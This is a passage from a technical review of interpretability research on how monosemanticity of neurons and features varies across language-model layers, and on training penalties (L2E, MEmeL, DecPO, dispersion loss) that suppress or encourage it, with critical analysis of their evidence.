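The choice of concepts has a similar effect. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, trained probes on every layer of Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers. The probes tested for three kinds of information:

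| What the probe had to detect | Example | Layers where it worked best |
|---|---|---|
| A property of one thing | Whether an apple is edible | 2 to 7 |
| A relation between two things | Whether a church and an organ are related | 8 to 12 |
| An analogy between four things | Whether seed is to tree as egg is to chicken | 10 to 15 |

Early layers look best if a researcher tests only properties of single objects, but middle layers look best if the tests cover only analogies. The position of the text also matters. When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after the text and probed the last word, the best layers moved deeper.

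The results for the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B also complicate the idea of a simple sequence of stages. Information about relations and analogies peaked at layers 12 to 16, fell, and peaked again at layers 25 to 33. Bogdan suggests that large models may move back and forth between levels of abstraction, or build up several kinds of abstraction in parallel. These probes used whole layers, so a peak shows where information is easy to read, not whether single neurons represent it. But if a study looks for neurons using only one kind of concept, the best layer for that concept could easily be mistaken for the most monosemantic layer overall.

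### Rare and simple features

Some measures give higher scores to neurons that fire rarely, and firing rates vary with depth. In the OPT models, the layers with the most dead neurons are all in the first half, and the other neurons in those layers fire the most rarely. If neurons fired on 1% of inputs in an early layer and 10% in a later one, their Monosemanticity Scores when active would be about 99 and 9, even if every neuron in both layers had two unrelated triggers.

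The False Killing Rate counts only the highest of these scores, so it mostly tests neurons that fire unusually rarely and may not be typical of their layer.

Some units that seem dead fire on other text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took SAE features from Gemma-2-2B that appeared dead and wrote prompts based on the tokens those features promoted or suppressed. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream but only 9% of those from feed-forward blocks. Most needed only one suitable token at the start of a text, so activating them does not prove that they have a clear meaning.

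Explanation scores can also be high because features are simple. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. In many cases the scores were similar, especially for larger models. When they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, scores fell to about chance.

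Random weights can produce explainable features because a token with a fixed embedding still leaves a recognisable pattern after passing through them. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread across different tokens. Features became less tied to single tokens with depth in the trained models, but not in the random ones. An explanation score that stays flat across layers can therefore hide a real change from simple word features to more abstract ones, and a falling score may partly reflect the loss of features that were easy to describe.

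### Words that look like several concepts

A neuron may respond to "bank" whether the word means a lender or the side of a river. Someone who counts meanings would call the neuron polysemantic, but it could equally be a monosemantic detector for the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much such ambiguous words affect apparent overlap in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

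They used sentences containing 407 words with several meanings and recorded the feed-forward neurons at those words. They then compared the activations for four kinds of sentence pair. The similarities below are made up to show how the method works:

| Pair | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Same word, same meaning | 0.5 |
| Same word, different meaning | 0.4 |
| Different word, same meaning | 0.2 |
| Different word, different meaning | 0.1 |

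Their *lexical contribution ratio* is the difference between the two middle rows divided by the difference between the top and bottom rows. Here the ratio is (0.4 − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5. It is 1 if only the word matters and 0 if word and meaning matter equally.

Ait Hou and Hwa found that the effects of sharing a word and sharing a meaning roughly add up. If they add exactly, the share of the overlap caused by the word is (1 + ratio) / 2, not the ratio itself. In the example, sharing a word adds 0.3 to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds 0.1, so the word accounts for 75% of the total increase.

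In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.735 in the first layer to 0.290 in the last, which corresponds to a fall in the word's share from about 87% to 65%. The decline was not steady, and larger models showed bigger reversals:

| Model | First layer | Low point partway through | Later high point | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.735 | 0.418 (layer 7) | 0.462 (layer 9) | 0.290 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.913 | 0.360 (layer 15) | 0.440 (layer 30) | 0.288 |
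| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.911 | 0.262 (layer 10) | 0.476 (layer 20) | 0.261 |

(For the two larger models, the researchers list only about every fifth layer.)

Much of the early effect comes directly from the input. The ratio for GPT-2's token embeddings, before any layer has processed them, is already 0.713. The later decline fits Voita and colleagues' finding that many early neurons remove information about the current token's identity.

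This can distort trends with depth. A measure that requires a unit's triggers to share a meaning will count some word detectors as polysemantic, probably most often in early layers. Correcting for this would make early layers look more monosemantic, so an apparent rise in monosemanticity with depth would shrink and might reverse. The rising scores for SAE features in Gemma and Llama may reflect this bias. Measures that accept a word as a concept, such as counts of token detectors, avoid the problem but may score early layers too high.

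The size of the distortion is uncertain. About 57% of the input pairs that activated apparently polysemantic neurons shared a word, but the researchers had deliberately chosen words with several meanings. Their correction for word identity reclassified only about 10% of the GPT-2 neurons that had seemed polysemantic. Shared words also cannot explain the early-layer neurons that respond to unrelated phrases such as "prime factors" and "International Coven".

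A smaller role for words doesn't necessarily mean that more neurons represent single meanings. In GPT-2, 0.88% of neurons in the first layer clearly distinguished two senses of a word, compared with 0.72% in the last.

SAEs do not remove the problem. Ait Hou and Hwa measured how many of the features active for a word responded about equally to two of its meanings. In the smaller of two sets of GPT-2 SAEs, the share was 32% at layer 0, 18% at layer 8 and 29% at layer 11. But such a feature is not always a word detector, since a feature for nouns would also respond equally to both meanings of "bank". One feature that the researchers interpret as encoding word form responded this way for 232 words and was active on 47.5% of inputs, so it probably represents something much more general than any particular word.

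### Which conflicts can this explain?

These explanations account for some disagreements better than others:

| Apparent conflict | Likely explanation | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early neurons detect single words in OPT and GPT-2 but respond to many phrases in Pythia | Both kinds exist, because phrases greatly outnumber words | Fairly strong, since researchers found clear examples of both |
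| In GPT-2 models, later layers look worse by explanation scores but better by the weight-bias product | Explanation scores overlook effects on the output, and the product may not measure monosemanticity | Moderate |
| Pythia's middle layers contain context neurons but have the highest False Killing Rate | One study searched for particular neurons, while the other tested unusual activations and may not have used neurons at all | Weak, because no direct comparison tests this |
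| SAE features lose their advantage with depth in Pythia-70M but become clearer in Gemma and Llama | The studies used different SAE designs and scoring methods, and word identity may lower early scores in Gemma and Llama | Moderate for SAE design, weak for word identity |

Some trends may also disappear when measured more carefully. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) withdrew their earlier finding that features became more monosemantic with depth in a six-layer model of financial data, because better controls and continuous measures showed no such trend.

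## What happens when training makes neurons less monosemantic, and in which layers does it help?

Measurements on a trained model can show which layers contain monosemantic neurons, but not whether those neurons improve the model. Some researchers have tested this by suppressing such neurons during training, sometimes only in certain layers. In language models the gains have been small, and the best layers to target vary between tests.

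### The hypothesis about model size

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Learning from Emergence*, a paper presented at the KDD conference in 2024, that a decline in influential monosemantic neurons is one reason language models improve so much as they grow. If so, suppressing these neurons in a smaller model might bring some of the same benefit.

The premise that neurons are less monosemantic in larger models is doubtful. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues in which removing a French neuron had a smaller effect in larger Pythia models, but this may be simply because one neuron is a smaller share of a larger network. Gurnee and colleagues also found that some concepts get a dedicated neuron only in larger models. The theory of superposition gives another reason for doubt, because concepts don't have to share neurons as much when a model has more of them.

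Even if monosemantic neurons lose influence as models grow, this could be a side effect of growth rather than a cause of better performance. Yan and colleagues reject the hypothesis that reducing monosemanticity improves performance, and argue for encouraging monosemanticity instead. Training experiments test this better than comparisons between models of different sizes, because they change monosemanticity while keeping model size fixed.

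### Reverse Deactivation

The 2023 method, called MEmeL, is a small module that sits after a layer during training. It uses a technique called *Reverse Deactivation*, which works as follows for each input:

1. Calculate each neuron's Monosemanticity Score, which is high when the neuron's output is unusually far from its mean.
2. Select the neurons with the highest scores.
3. Replace their outputs with their means before passing them to the next layer.
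4. Calculate how each selected output should change to reduce the loss, and then push it in the opposite direction.

Without the last step, the method would backfire. Suppose a neuron has a mean output of 1 but outputs 5 on French text, which helps the model predict the next word. MEmeL replaces the 5 with 1. This makes the prediction worse, so a higher value would reduce the loss. An ordinary update would therefore raise the neuron's output on French text above 5 and make it stand out even more. Reversing the update moves the output down towards 1. Meanwhile, the rest of the network has to predict the next word without the neuron's usual signal, which pushes it towards using other neurons.

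Wang and colleagues tested MEmeL on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They placed modules after BERT's four middle attention layers and fine-tuned the model on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The average score rose from 79.6 to 80.2, and to 80.5 when they tuned the settings.

They also report t-tests, but they took the baseline scores from the original BERT paper instead of fine-tuning the unmodified model themselves. Some of the gain could therefore come from small differences in how the two groups fine-tuned BERT, and a t-test can't rule this out.

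### From fine-tuning to pretraining

BERT had already learned a great deal before MEmeL changed it. In their 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues tried to suppress monosemantic neurons during pretraining, when a model learns from scratch, and found that Reverse Deactivation fails in the early stages. It relies on the assumption that a neuron's unusual output is helping the model. The earlier example shows what happens when the assumption is wrong:

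| Effect of the neuron's output of 5 | Ordinary update | Reversed update |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces the loss | Raises the output | Lowers it towards the mean of 1 |
| Increases the loss | Lowers the output | Raises it further from the mean |

A new model's weights are random, so an unusual output may be as likely to hurt as to help. In that case, Reverse Deactivation would make many of the selected neurons more monosemantic.

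The 2025 method, L2E (short for "Learning Towards Emergence"), leaves the outputs in place and adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = log (z − z̄)²

Here z is an output with a high Monosemanticity Score and z̄ is its mean. The penalty pulls z towards z̄ whether or not the output is useful. If it is useful, the ordinary training loss pulls z away from z̄, and z can settle between z̄ and the value that minimises that loss.

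The logarithm of the score is log (z − z̄)² − log S², so if the variance S² stays fixed, lowering the penalty lowers this logarithm by the same amount.

The logarithm also limits the influence of extreme values. The slope of the penalty is 2/(z − z̄), which is 2 for an output 1 above the mean and 0.5 for an output 4 above it. Without the logarithm, the slopes would be 2 and 8, so the penalty would act most strongly on the most extreme outputs.

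L2E applies the penalty to about 2% of outputs. A larger share would include more outputs that are only slightly unusual, while a smaller share would leave more monosemantic neurons untouched. To select the outputs, L2E checks whether each score is above a threshold that moves during training. Finding the top 2% exactly would require ranking every score at every step, which is slow when a layer outputs millions of values.

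### Which layers gave the largest gains?

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, for 10% of the usual number of steps. For the largest model, they also compared three choices of layers. They tested each version both *zero-shot*, with only the question in the prompt, and *five-shot*, with five solved examples before the question. The average gains over ordinary training were:

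| Layers with the penalty | Zero-shot gain | Five-shot gain |
|---|---|---|
| First and last | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Middle third | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Middle two | 1.9% | 1.0% |

All six results are positive, but the ranking of the layer choices depends on the type of test. Applying the penalty to the middle two layers gives the largest gain in the zero-shot tests and the smallest in the five-shot tests. Extending it to the whole middle third cuts the zero-shot gain by more than half but triples the five-shot gain. If the penalty were most useful at a particular depth, we would expect the two kinds of test to agree more closely.

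The case for the middle layers also fits poorly with the hypothesis that monosemantic neurons hold a model back. The middle layers are the most polysemantic by the False Killing Rate, the group's own measure, so they should have the fewest harmful monosemantic neurons to suppress. L2E is also most likely to suppress the wrong outputs there. If the hypothesis is right, the penalty should help most in the first and last layers.

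It is plausible that the first and last layers need monosemantic neurons because they deal with specific inputs and outputs, while the middle layers can do without them. But this is a weaker claim, since it would mean that monosemantic neurons are harmful only in some layers, and counting them would not show which layers those are.

### Could the gains be due to chance?

Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, but we can estimate one source of random error from the number of test questions. If two models each answer 25% to 50% of the questions correctly on three 1,000-question tests, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, or less if the models tend to get the same questions right. On these assumptions, every difference between two rows of the table is within two standard errors. The 3.0% gain is harder to attribute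 to chance, but it is the largest of six results.

Training adds more randomness. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten training runs for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs differed in their random starting weights and in the order of the training text. Accuracy was mostly consistent between runs of the same size, which is somewhat reassuring for L2E. But two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs had sudden spikes in training loss and ended with unusual accuracy. Runs of the same size also agreed only moderately on individual answers.

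van der Wal and colleagues warn that conclusions from single training runs can be misleading. Using the same starting weights and text order with and without L2E would remove some of this variation, but the result could still be specific to that one starting point. Their released models offer a cheap partial check. They saved each run every 1,000 steps, so the versions from step 14,000 could show how much ordinary 70-million and 410-million-parameter models vary at the point where L2E training stopped, provided that the other training settings match.

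L2E's choice of tests is also a problem. One of its three main tests is ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science exam questions. None of the models in *PolyPythias* beat guessing on it, even after full training, so any change in the two smaller L2E models' scores is probably noise. The 2.8-billion-parameter model may be large enough for its score to be informative. The *PolyPythias* models did beat guessing on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler questions from the same source, so that test should be better at detecting a real improvement, but L2E mostly made ARC-Easy scores worse.

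The results are also limited because L2E training stopped at 10% of a full Pythia run, after about 14,300 of 143,000 steps. In *PolyPythias*, accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in all but the largest of the five model sizes. The L2E runs stopped near the beginning of this period, so a gain at that point could disappear later, or L2E could make the later decline smaller.

### Does L2E change neurons or only their axes?

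L2E penalizes the outputs of whole blocks, which feed into the residual stream, rather than the neurons inside the feed-forward block. Since the residual stream has no privileged basis, a model could satisfy the penalty without changing what it represents.

Suppose 100 independent features each have their own coordinate and are each active with strength 1 on 1% of tokens. When a feature is active, its coordinate has a Monosemanticity Score of 99. Now rotate the axes so that almost every coordinate combines all 100 features, half with a weight of 0.1 and half with a weight of −0.1. When a single feature is active, one of these coordinates has:

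- a value of 0.1 or −0.1
- a mean of 0
- a variance of 0.0099
- a Monosemanticity Score of 0.01/0.0099, or about 1

The score has fallen from 99 to 1, but the model has lost no information, and later layers can reverse the rotation. In practice the coordinates are not completely interchangeable, but mixing them might still be easier during training than changing how the model represents concepts.

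A model could also lower the penalty by making all of a block's outputs smaller. Halving every output lowers the penalty by 2 ln 2, or about 1.4, but leaves the Monosemanticity Score unchanged because the variance shrinks too.

Any benefit from L2E might then have little to do with monosemanticity. For example, discouraging extreme values might make training more stable. Applying an equally strong penalty to unusual values along random directions could test this. If the gains were similar, monosemanticity would be an unlikely explanation.

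### Stronger experiments on image models

Earlier work on image classifiers dealt with several of these problems. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, penalised neurons for responding mainly to one class of image. (In these networks, a "neuron" is a whole channel, which looks for the same pattern at every position in the image.) They measured this preference with a selectivity index:

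selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average activation on all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The researchers added the average selectivity of all neurons to the training loss, multiplied by a constant that set the strength of the penalty. They trained each version 20 times from different random starting points.

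| Network and images | Change in average selectivity | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | Reduced about 2.5 times | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | Reduced about 20 times | Fell by about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | Reduced 5 times | Fell by 0.5% |

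The gain of two percentage points for ResNet18 is much larger than the variation between runs. In the other networks, neurons were more selective than they needed to be, but making them less selective did not improve accuracy. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks.

Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the networks had only rotated their axes. They searched each layer for the mixture of neurons with the highest possible selectivity. A rotation would leave this maximum unchanged, but it fell as the penalty became stronger, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it stayed about the same. Near the output, the penalty may have mostly moved selectivity from individual neurons to mixtures of them.

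A neuron can be monosemantic without being selective for a class. One that detects only fur, for example, would have low class selectivity because many kinds of animal have fur, so the penalty would barely affect it. These experiments therefore test only one kind of monosemantic neuron, in image classifiers.

### Early layers and early training

Leavitt and Morcos also applied the penalty to only the first three or last three layers. Applying it to the first three improved ResNet18 and had little or no effect on ResNet20. In the last three, a weak penalty improved ResNet18 by less than half a percentage point, a slightly stronger one did not improve it, and ResNet20 got worse. They concluded that selective neurons are less necessary, or more harmful, in early layers than in late ones.

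This may not be true of language models, but it points to a weakness in the L2E comparison. Wang and colleagues treated the first and last layers as one group. If the penalty helped in the first layers and hurt in the last, as it did to some extent in the image models, the two effects would partly cancel out, and the small gains for the group could hide the difference.

The timing of the penalty may matter as much as the layer. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked class selectivity in a larger image network, ResNet-50, as it learned to classify ImageNet images. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network in the first few passes through the data, then fell quickly in the early and middle layers but remained high in the last ones.

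To find out whether the early rise was useful, the researchers penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers, introducing the penalty at different times in training. Accuracy fell significantly when the penalty applied from the beginning, but changed little when it was introduced after five passes through the data. These results are averages over five runs from different starting points.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective neurons act as a shortcut at the start of training, when the network behaves almost like a single linear layer and late layers can make rough classifications by reusing selective signals from early ones. The network needs this shortcut less as it learns more complex functions. In ResNet18, however, a penalty throughout training improved accuracy, so the effect may depend on the network or the difficulty of the task.

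L2E has been tested only in the first tenth of pretraining, which may be the worst time to suppress monosemantic neurons if language models also rely on them early in training. A version that began later might give larger gains and work best in different layers.

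## What happens when training decorrelates activations, and why does the layer matter?

L2E suppresses monosemantic neurons, but Yan and colleagues argue that training should encourage them. They added a penalty that pushes apart a layer's activations for different texts, and Llama models trained with it did better on tests of toxicity, sycophancy and positive thinking. The gains depended heavily on which layer they applied the penalty to, which Yan and colleagues attribute to differences in monosemanticity between layers. Their paper is the most direct attempt to link monosemanticity to the choice of layer in training, but they did not test this explanation, and others fit their results at least as well.

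### How preference training works

The penalty is an addition to *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), a common method for adjusting a trained model to human preferences. DPO uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred response A and a rejected response B. It compares the probabilities p that the model gives to these responses with the probabilities p₀ from a frozen copy of the original model:

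u = β [log (p(A) / p₀(A)) − log (p(B) / p₀(B))]

loss = log (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

At the start, the model and the copy assign the same probabilities, so u is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises log p(A) by 2 and lowers log p(B) by 3. If the constant β is 0.1, u rises to 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47.

The loss never reaches zero, however large u becomes. With few training pairs, a model can keep lowering it by learning superficial differences between the preferred and rejected responses, which won't help with new prompts. Yan and colleagues designed their penalty partly to reduce this overfitting.

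### Does DPO make models more monosemantic?

Yan and colleagues first measured the effect of DPO alone. The weight-bias product rose in all three GPT-2 models they trained, and feature decorrelation rose clearly in Llama-2-7B. They concluded that monosemanticity is a desirable result of preference training.

Both measurements have other possible explanations. DPO rewards a model for treating preferred and rejected responses differently, so its activations for them would probably become more distinct even if no neuron became monosemantic. A rise in the weight-bias product is also ambiguous. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks to recover known features from compressed inputs, so they could check directly which neurons were monosemantic. Those neurons had moderately negative biases, while the most polysemantic neurons had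 positive ones. If the same is true of GPT-2, a rise in the product could mean that neurons became less monosemantic.

Yan and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that DPO reduces toxic text by acting on a few neurons that promote it. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They identified the 256 neurons whose output directions best matched a probe for toxicity, then ran the original model with those neurons set to the values they have after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity, depending on the model. They attribute the full effect to shifts in activation across all the feed-forward neurons, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that DPO works mainly by making a few neurons specialise.

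More recent work suggests that DPO's internal effects depend on the model. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six preference-training methods on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In each layer, they trained a linear probe to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. DPO made the two harder to separate in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, although neither model did worse on a general test of conversation. These probes use the whole residual stream, so they don't measure the monosemanticity of neurons. But the result gives reason to doubt that successful preference training always makes a model's internal distinctions clearer.

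### The decorrelation penalty

Yan and colleagues call their method Decorrelated Policy Optimization, or DecPO. It adds this penalty to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.0001:

penalty = ‖zzᵀ − I‖²

If each row of z is the activation vector for one text, each entry of zzᵀ is the dot product of two such vectors. The identity matrix I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The squared Frobenius norm ‖·‖² sums the squares of a matrix's entries, so the penalty is zero only when every vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others.

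The paper calls zzᵀ a matrix of correlations between features, which could also mean correlations between neurons. For the formula as written, the choice makes no difference to training. With n texts and d neurons, the two versions expand to:

‖zzᵀ − I‖² = tr((zzᵀ)²) − 2 tr(zzᵀ) + n

‖zᵀz − I‖² = tr((zᵀz)²) − 2 tr(zᵀz) + d

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The traces are the same in both lines, so the penalties differ only by the constant n − d.

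A more serious problem is that the penalty depends on the length of the vectors as well as the angles between them. With two texts, it takes these values:

| Activation vectors | Feature decorrelation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length 2, 60° apart | 0.5 | 26 |
| Length 2, 90° apart | 1 | 18 |
| Length 1, 60° apart | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Length 1, 90° apart | 1 | 0 |

Starting from the first row, training can lower the penalty from 26 to 18 by making the vectors perpendicular, or to 0.5 by halving their length without changing the angle. Part of DecPO's effect could therefore come from smaller activations, unless the activations were rescaled first.

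DecPO did increase decorrelation. In Llama-2-7B, decorrelation rose quickly under both DPO and DecPO and then fell, which Yan and colleagues interpret as overfitting. DecPO slowed the fall, and the gap between the methods was largest late in training. A useful comparison would be to stop ordinary DPO when decorrelation is near its peak, which might preserve much of it without an added penalty.

The evidence that DecPO also made neurons more monosemantic is weaker. Yan and colleagues found that the values within each activation vector varied more under DecPO than under DPO, especially in deeper layers. They treat this as a sign that only a few neurons were strongly active. But variance also depends on scale, so doubling every value in a vector quadruples the variance without changing how many neurons are active.

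The paper also translates the most prominent directions in each layer into tokens. In Llama-2-7B trained on the toxicity data, the early layers gave mostly fragments of words, while the last layer gave "killed", "destroyed" and "attacked". This is weak evidence for DecPO, because directions near the output are generally easier to translate into tokens, and the paper lists no tokens for the model before DecPO.

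### What the tests found

Yan and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, its chat version and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three tasks. GPT-3.5 judged each response with a yes or no.

- **Toxicity:** The training data contains 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. In the test, the model has to continue a toxic prompt without being toxic or refusing.
- **Cognitive reframing:** The model has to offer a positive thought about a given situation.
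- **Sycophancy:** The model reads a profile of a user and has to choose the answer that doesn't match the user's views. For a user who campaigns against animal products, the preferred answer defends their use.

They compared DecPO with several alternatives, including supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good responses, and DPO with an L1 penalty, which pushes activations towards zero. The scores are percentages, and the paper treats higher as better:

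| Model and task | Fine-tuning | DPO | DPO with L1 | DecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, toxicity | 26.0 | 44.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, reframing | 31.7 | 45.6 | 47.8 | 53.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, sycophancy | 20.0 | 11.1 | 13.3 | 22.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, toxicity | 24.0 | 30.0 | 28.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, reframing | 67.2 | 69.5 | 62.8 | 75.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, sycophancy | 64.4 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 74.0 |
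| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, toxicity | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reframing | 72.5 | 78.3 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, sycophancy | 11.1 | 13.3 | 11.1 | 17.8 |

DecPO scored higher than DPO in all nine comparisons. The paper's text says the L1 penalty never matched DecPO, but L1 scored 58 to DecPO's 57 on toxicity in Llama 3, a difference too small to matter. The L1 results are more important as a control because they show that a different penalty can provide some of the same benefit. On toxicity in Llama-2-7B, L1 produced half of DecPO's 12-point gain over DPO.

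The tests also seem to be small. Every toxicity score is a whole number, which would fit a test set of 100 prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two models would be about 7 percentage points, so the gains of 12 and 13 points in the Llama 2 models would both be slightly under two standard errors. Using the same prompts for both models could make the comparison more precise. The sycophancy scores for Llama-2-7B and Llama 3 are all multiples of 1/45. If there were 45 questions, DecPO raised Llama 3's score from six answers to eight.

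It isn't clear whether a higher sycophancy score is better. Under the published instructions, GPT-3.5 answers "yes" if a response is sycophantic, while on the other two tasks "yes" means the response is good. If the scores are the share of "yes" answers, DecPO made all three models more sycophantic than DPO did.

The toxicity scores count a refusal as a failure, so they reflect both how often a model refuses and how toxic its writing is. Yan and colleagues note that the chat models often responded to toxic prompts with an apology. A higher score for these models could therefore mean that they refused less often, with no change in the toxicity of what they wrote.

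The paper suggests that the gains may come from a wider gap between the model's implicit rewards for preferred and rejected responses. But it also explains overfitting as a tendency to make this gap too wide. The gap also widened on evaluation data, which supports the case for DecPO but doesn't connect the improvement to monosemanticity.

### Why did the best layer differ between tasks?

Yan and colleagues applied the penalty to one layer at a time in the two Llama 2 models. It worked best in the middle layers for toxicity and in very early layers for cognitive reframing. They suggest that performance was so sensitive to the layer because monosemanticity varies between layers.

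Comparing each layer's decorrelation before training with the gain from regularising that layer would test this, but the paper reports no such comparison. It also doesn't predict which way the relationship should go, so almost any pattern of results would fit. The penalty might help most in layers with low monosemanticity, which have the most room to improve, or in layers with high monosemanticity, where it could strengthen existing distinctions.

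The paper is also inconsistent about depth. It describes Llama 2's late layers as less monosemantic because decorrelation falls there, but later, referring to the weight-bias product in GPT-2, it says that monosemantic characteristics are "more prevalent in deeper layers". Neither description explains why the middle layers should be best for toxicity.

A single monosemanticity profile for each model can't explain why two tasks have different best layers, either, because the most monosemantic layer would be the same for both tasks. Measuring monosemanticity separately for the concepts in each task could explain the difference. A model might have monosemantic neurons for insults in its middle layers and for emotional words in its early layers. Yan and colleagues measured decorrelation on each dataset, so they could check whether the profiles differ in a way that matches the best layers. But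 this would be a claim about where the model represents particular concepts, not about which layers are more monosemantic overall.

They also suggest that a constraint in an early layer has cumulative effects, because it changes the input to every later layer. This is certainly true of the architecture. But a penalty on one layer's activations directly trains only that layer and the ones before it. In a 32-layer model, a penalty near the start therefore trains few layers but affects many, and a penalty near the end does the reverse. This trade-off could favour a layer in between even if all layers were equally monosemantic, but it doesn't by itself explain why the best layer changes with the task.

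The strength of the penalty may also have varied between layers. Doubling the length of the activation vectors multiplies each squared dot product by 16, so if activations are larger in some layers, as they often are, a fixed weight of 0.0001 penalizes those layers much more strongly. The best layer for a task might then be the one where the penalty happened to have the right strength. Rescaling the activations, or tuning the weight separately for each layer, would rule this out.

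Some evidence suggests that tasks benefit from different amounts of decorrelation even at a fixed layer. In *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*, Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025) ran several slightly different versions of a 500-million-parameter model in parallel and penalised correlations between their activations at one preset layer. Four versions worked best on three tests for made-up content, and eight on a test of resisting memorised phrases. A single version was best on most tests of factual recall. The comparison with DecPO is loose because this penalty decorrelates activations between versions of the model, not between texts.

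Finally, the pattern could be partly chance. Even if the layer made no difference, some layer would score highest on each task, and it would usually be a different one. With a standard error of 5 points for each score and independent errors, the best of eight equally good layers would on average score about 7 points above their true level. If the main results also use the best layer for each task, some of DecPO's advantage over DPO could have the same cause. Repeating the experiment with several random seeds, and choosing the layer on separate prompts, would test both possibilities.

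### Do other regularisers favour the same layers?

*Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with DecPO, reached a different conclusion about which layers work best. It added a constraint on SAE features to preference training. The method passed activations from one layer of both the trained model and its original version through an SAE, averaged the features over each response, and penalised the squared differences between the strongest ones. In tests on shallow, middle and deep layers of Gemma-2-2B, the constraint worked best near the output.

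Their explanation is that if the constraint is applied too early, the layers after it receive no training signal from it, so they can still change in unwanted ways. This reasoning doesn't involve monosemanticity, and it makes sense for a method that tries to preserve the original model's features. DecPO tries to change a layer's activations, so it may gain more from having many later layers that can use the changes. The best depth for a regulariser may depend on its purpose as much as on the layer's contents.

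A better match between measurement and intervention comes from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*. They measured the cosine similarity between the residual-stream vectors of different tokens in the same text. In GPT-2 it rose with depth until almost all the vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. To counter this, they added a loss that falls as the angles between vectors grow:

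dispersion loss = log Σ exp(−θᵢⱼ / πτ)

Here θᵢⱼ is the angle between the vectors for tokens i and j, the sum covers all pairs, and τ is a constant that controls how much the closest pairs dominate. Unlike the DecPO penalty, this loss doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths.

Liu and colleagues continued training GPT-2 on 200 million tokens, with three random seeds. Ordinary training gave an average score of 34.95 over ten language tests, and adding the dispersion loss to every layer raised it to 35.61. Applying the loss only to the second half of the layers, where the vectors were most alike, gave better results than applying it only to the first half. The similarity of the vectors therefore predicted where the loss would help more, which is the kind of evidence the DecPO paper lacks. But the differences were tiny. Training with the loss on the later layers gave 33.3, against 33.0 for the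 earlier layers, on one test of predicting a missing word, and 43.9 against 43.3 on a test of truthfulness. Using only the later layers also gave a lower average (35.37) than using them all.

We can learn little about monosemanticity from the comparison, since vectors can spread out without any coordinate gaining a clear meaning. Liu and colleagues also tested a loss that reduces correlations between coordinates. They standardised the coordinates first, so this loss differs from one that separates tokens. The decorrelation loss helped less than the dispersion loss in all four models.

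The benefit of dispersion over a full training run is also less certain than the average score suggests. When Liu and colleagues trained a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model from scratch, dispersion raised the average of ten scores from 34.84 to 36.01, but four of the scores fell. TruthfulQA alone accounted for 7.4 of the 11.7 points gained across the ten scores. Without it, the average gain would be about 0.5 points.

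In *SASFT* (2025), Deng, Wan and colleagues used monosemantic features more directly, to stop models from switching into the wrong language in the middle of a response. They found SAE features that were much more active on one language than on others. During fine-tuning, they penalised a feature for exceeding a threshold α on text in any other language:

penalty = Σ ReLU(f − α)

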